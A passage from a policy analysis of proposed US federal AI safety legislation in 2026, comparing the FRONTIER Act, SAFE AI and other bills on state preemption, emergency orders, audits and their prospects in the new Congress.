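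The wording is less clear about laws already in force. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law predates the federal one. A developer would say that the ban on enforcement must cover existing laws, since states could not adopt new ones anyway. Unlike the June draft, the July text also has no expiry date, so a state that saw a new danger would have to wait for Congress to act.

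By December, none of the three leading proposals would have overridden stronger state laws. Jacobs describes SAFE AI as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Developers would have to meet both the federal standard and any stricter state standards. This would cost more but would rarely create conflicting duties, because a company that passes the strictest audit can usually pass the others.

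### Objections from industry, safety groups and civil libertarians

Free-market critics object mainly to licensing because, as Daniel Lyons argues, start-ups can't afford it as easily as established firms can. This objection applies more to MONITOR than to the FRONTIER Act, which reserves its most expensive duties for companies that have already spent $10 billion. But even under the FRONTIER Act, a young laboratory could face an emergency order without having lawyers who have dealt with the department before.

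Safety and consumer groups think the weaker bills leave too much to the companies. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked for binding standards that the government would set and enforce, mandatory independent audits, and no preemption of stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act includes the audits but lacks the binding standards and would preempt stronger state laws. Trahan's revision addresses preemption but still lacks the binding standards.

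Under binding standards, someone would have to decide what level of hacking ability is too much, and revise that decision as models and defences improve. SAFE AI gives this task to the government. Government standards would be more legitimate than a developer's own, but each new administration could change them to suit its priorities.

Civil-liberties concerns can be raised both for and against stronger rules. Demand Progress Action, which campaigns against government surveillance, signed the September letter supporting them. Yet the July FRONTIER Act would give one Cabinet member a good deal of power. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a model that millions of people use could be withdrawn for 45 days without a public explanation. Congressional committees would receive a copy within three days.

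An order would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted together with the developer, so a website that kept distributing the model's weights at the developer's request could face the same penalties. Binding these other parties may be necessary to make an order work, but it is also the part of the order most likely to affect researchers and publishers who have no influence over how the developer trained the model. Congress could limit it to people who knowingly help the developer evade the order.

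### The September talks in the Senate

A bipartisan bill seemed close for a few weeks in September. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters (2026) reported, in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, that the Commerce Secretary would be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking these steps.

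*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes how the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The safety groups sent their letter two days after that report. A duty of care would have gone further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because a developer could break the law through carelessness even if it had followed its own framework exactly.

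These talks had produced no known bipartisan bill by early December. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Schiff's bill followed. Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE AI, a House draft with one Republican supporter, as the only bipartisan one of the three leading proposals.

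In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The new Congress in January 2027

Bills that have not become law expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them the same day, but the bills must start over in committee. This would set SAFE AI back less than the FRONTIER Act, because SAFE AI was still a discussion draft in December.

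Democrats will then control Congress, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes. This should help Trahan, Schiff and the sponsors of SAFE AI. A bill that cancels stronger state laws will probably be harder to advance. Casar may also get a hearing for his proposed ban on AI that builds better AI.

Even a party that controls Congress needs 60 votes in the Senate to pass most bills, and two thirds of each chamber to override a veto by President Trump. He has asked for a single national policy on AI, so he may insist on the preemption that the December proposals leave out. The administration might also dislike the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, which would restrict the informal power it used over Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

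The White House has considered giving its voluntary accord legal force, and the July FRONTIER Act drew support from three Republicans. A compromise might combine emergency orders and mandatory outside assessments with limited preemption of state laws on the same subjects. Safety groups would object to the preemption, and developers would object to any standard they had not written, but both would gain something they lack now.

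Even if Congress reached a quick compromise and passed SAFE AI in June 2027, most of the law's duties would not begin until December 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. The emergency powers would be available almost immediately, but until the embedded evaluators started work, the Secretary would depend largely on information that developers chose to share or that other laws already required them to report.
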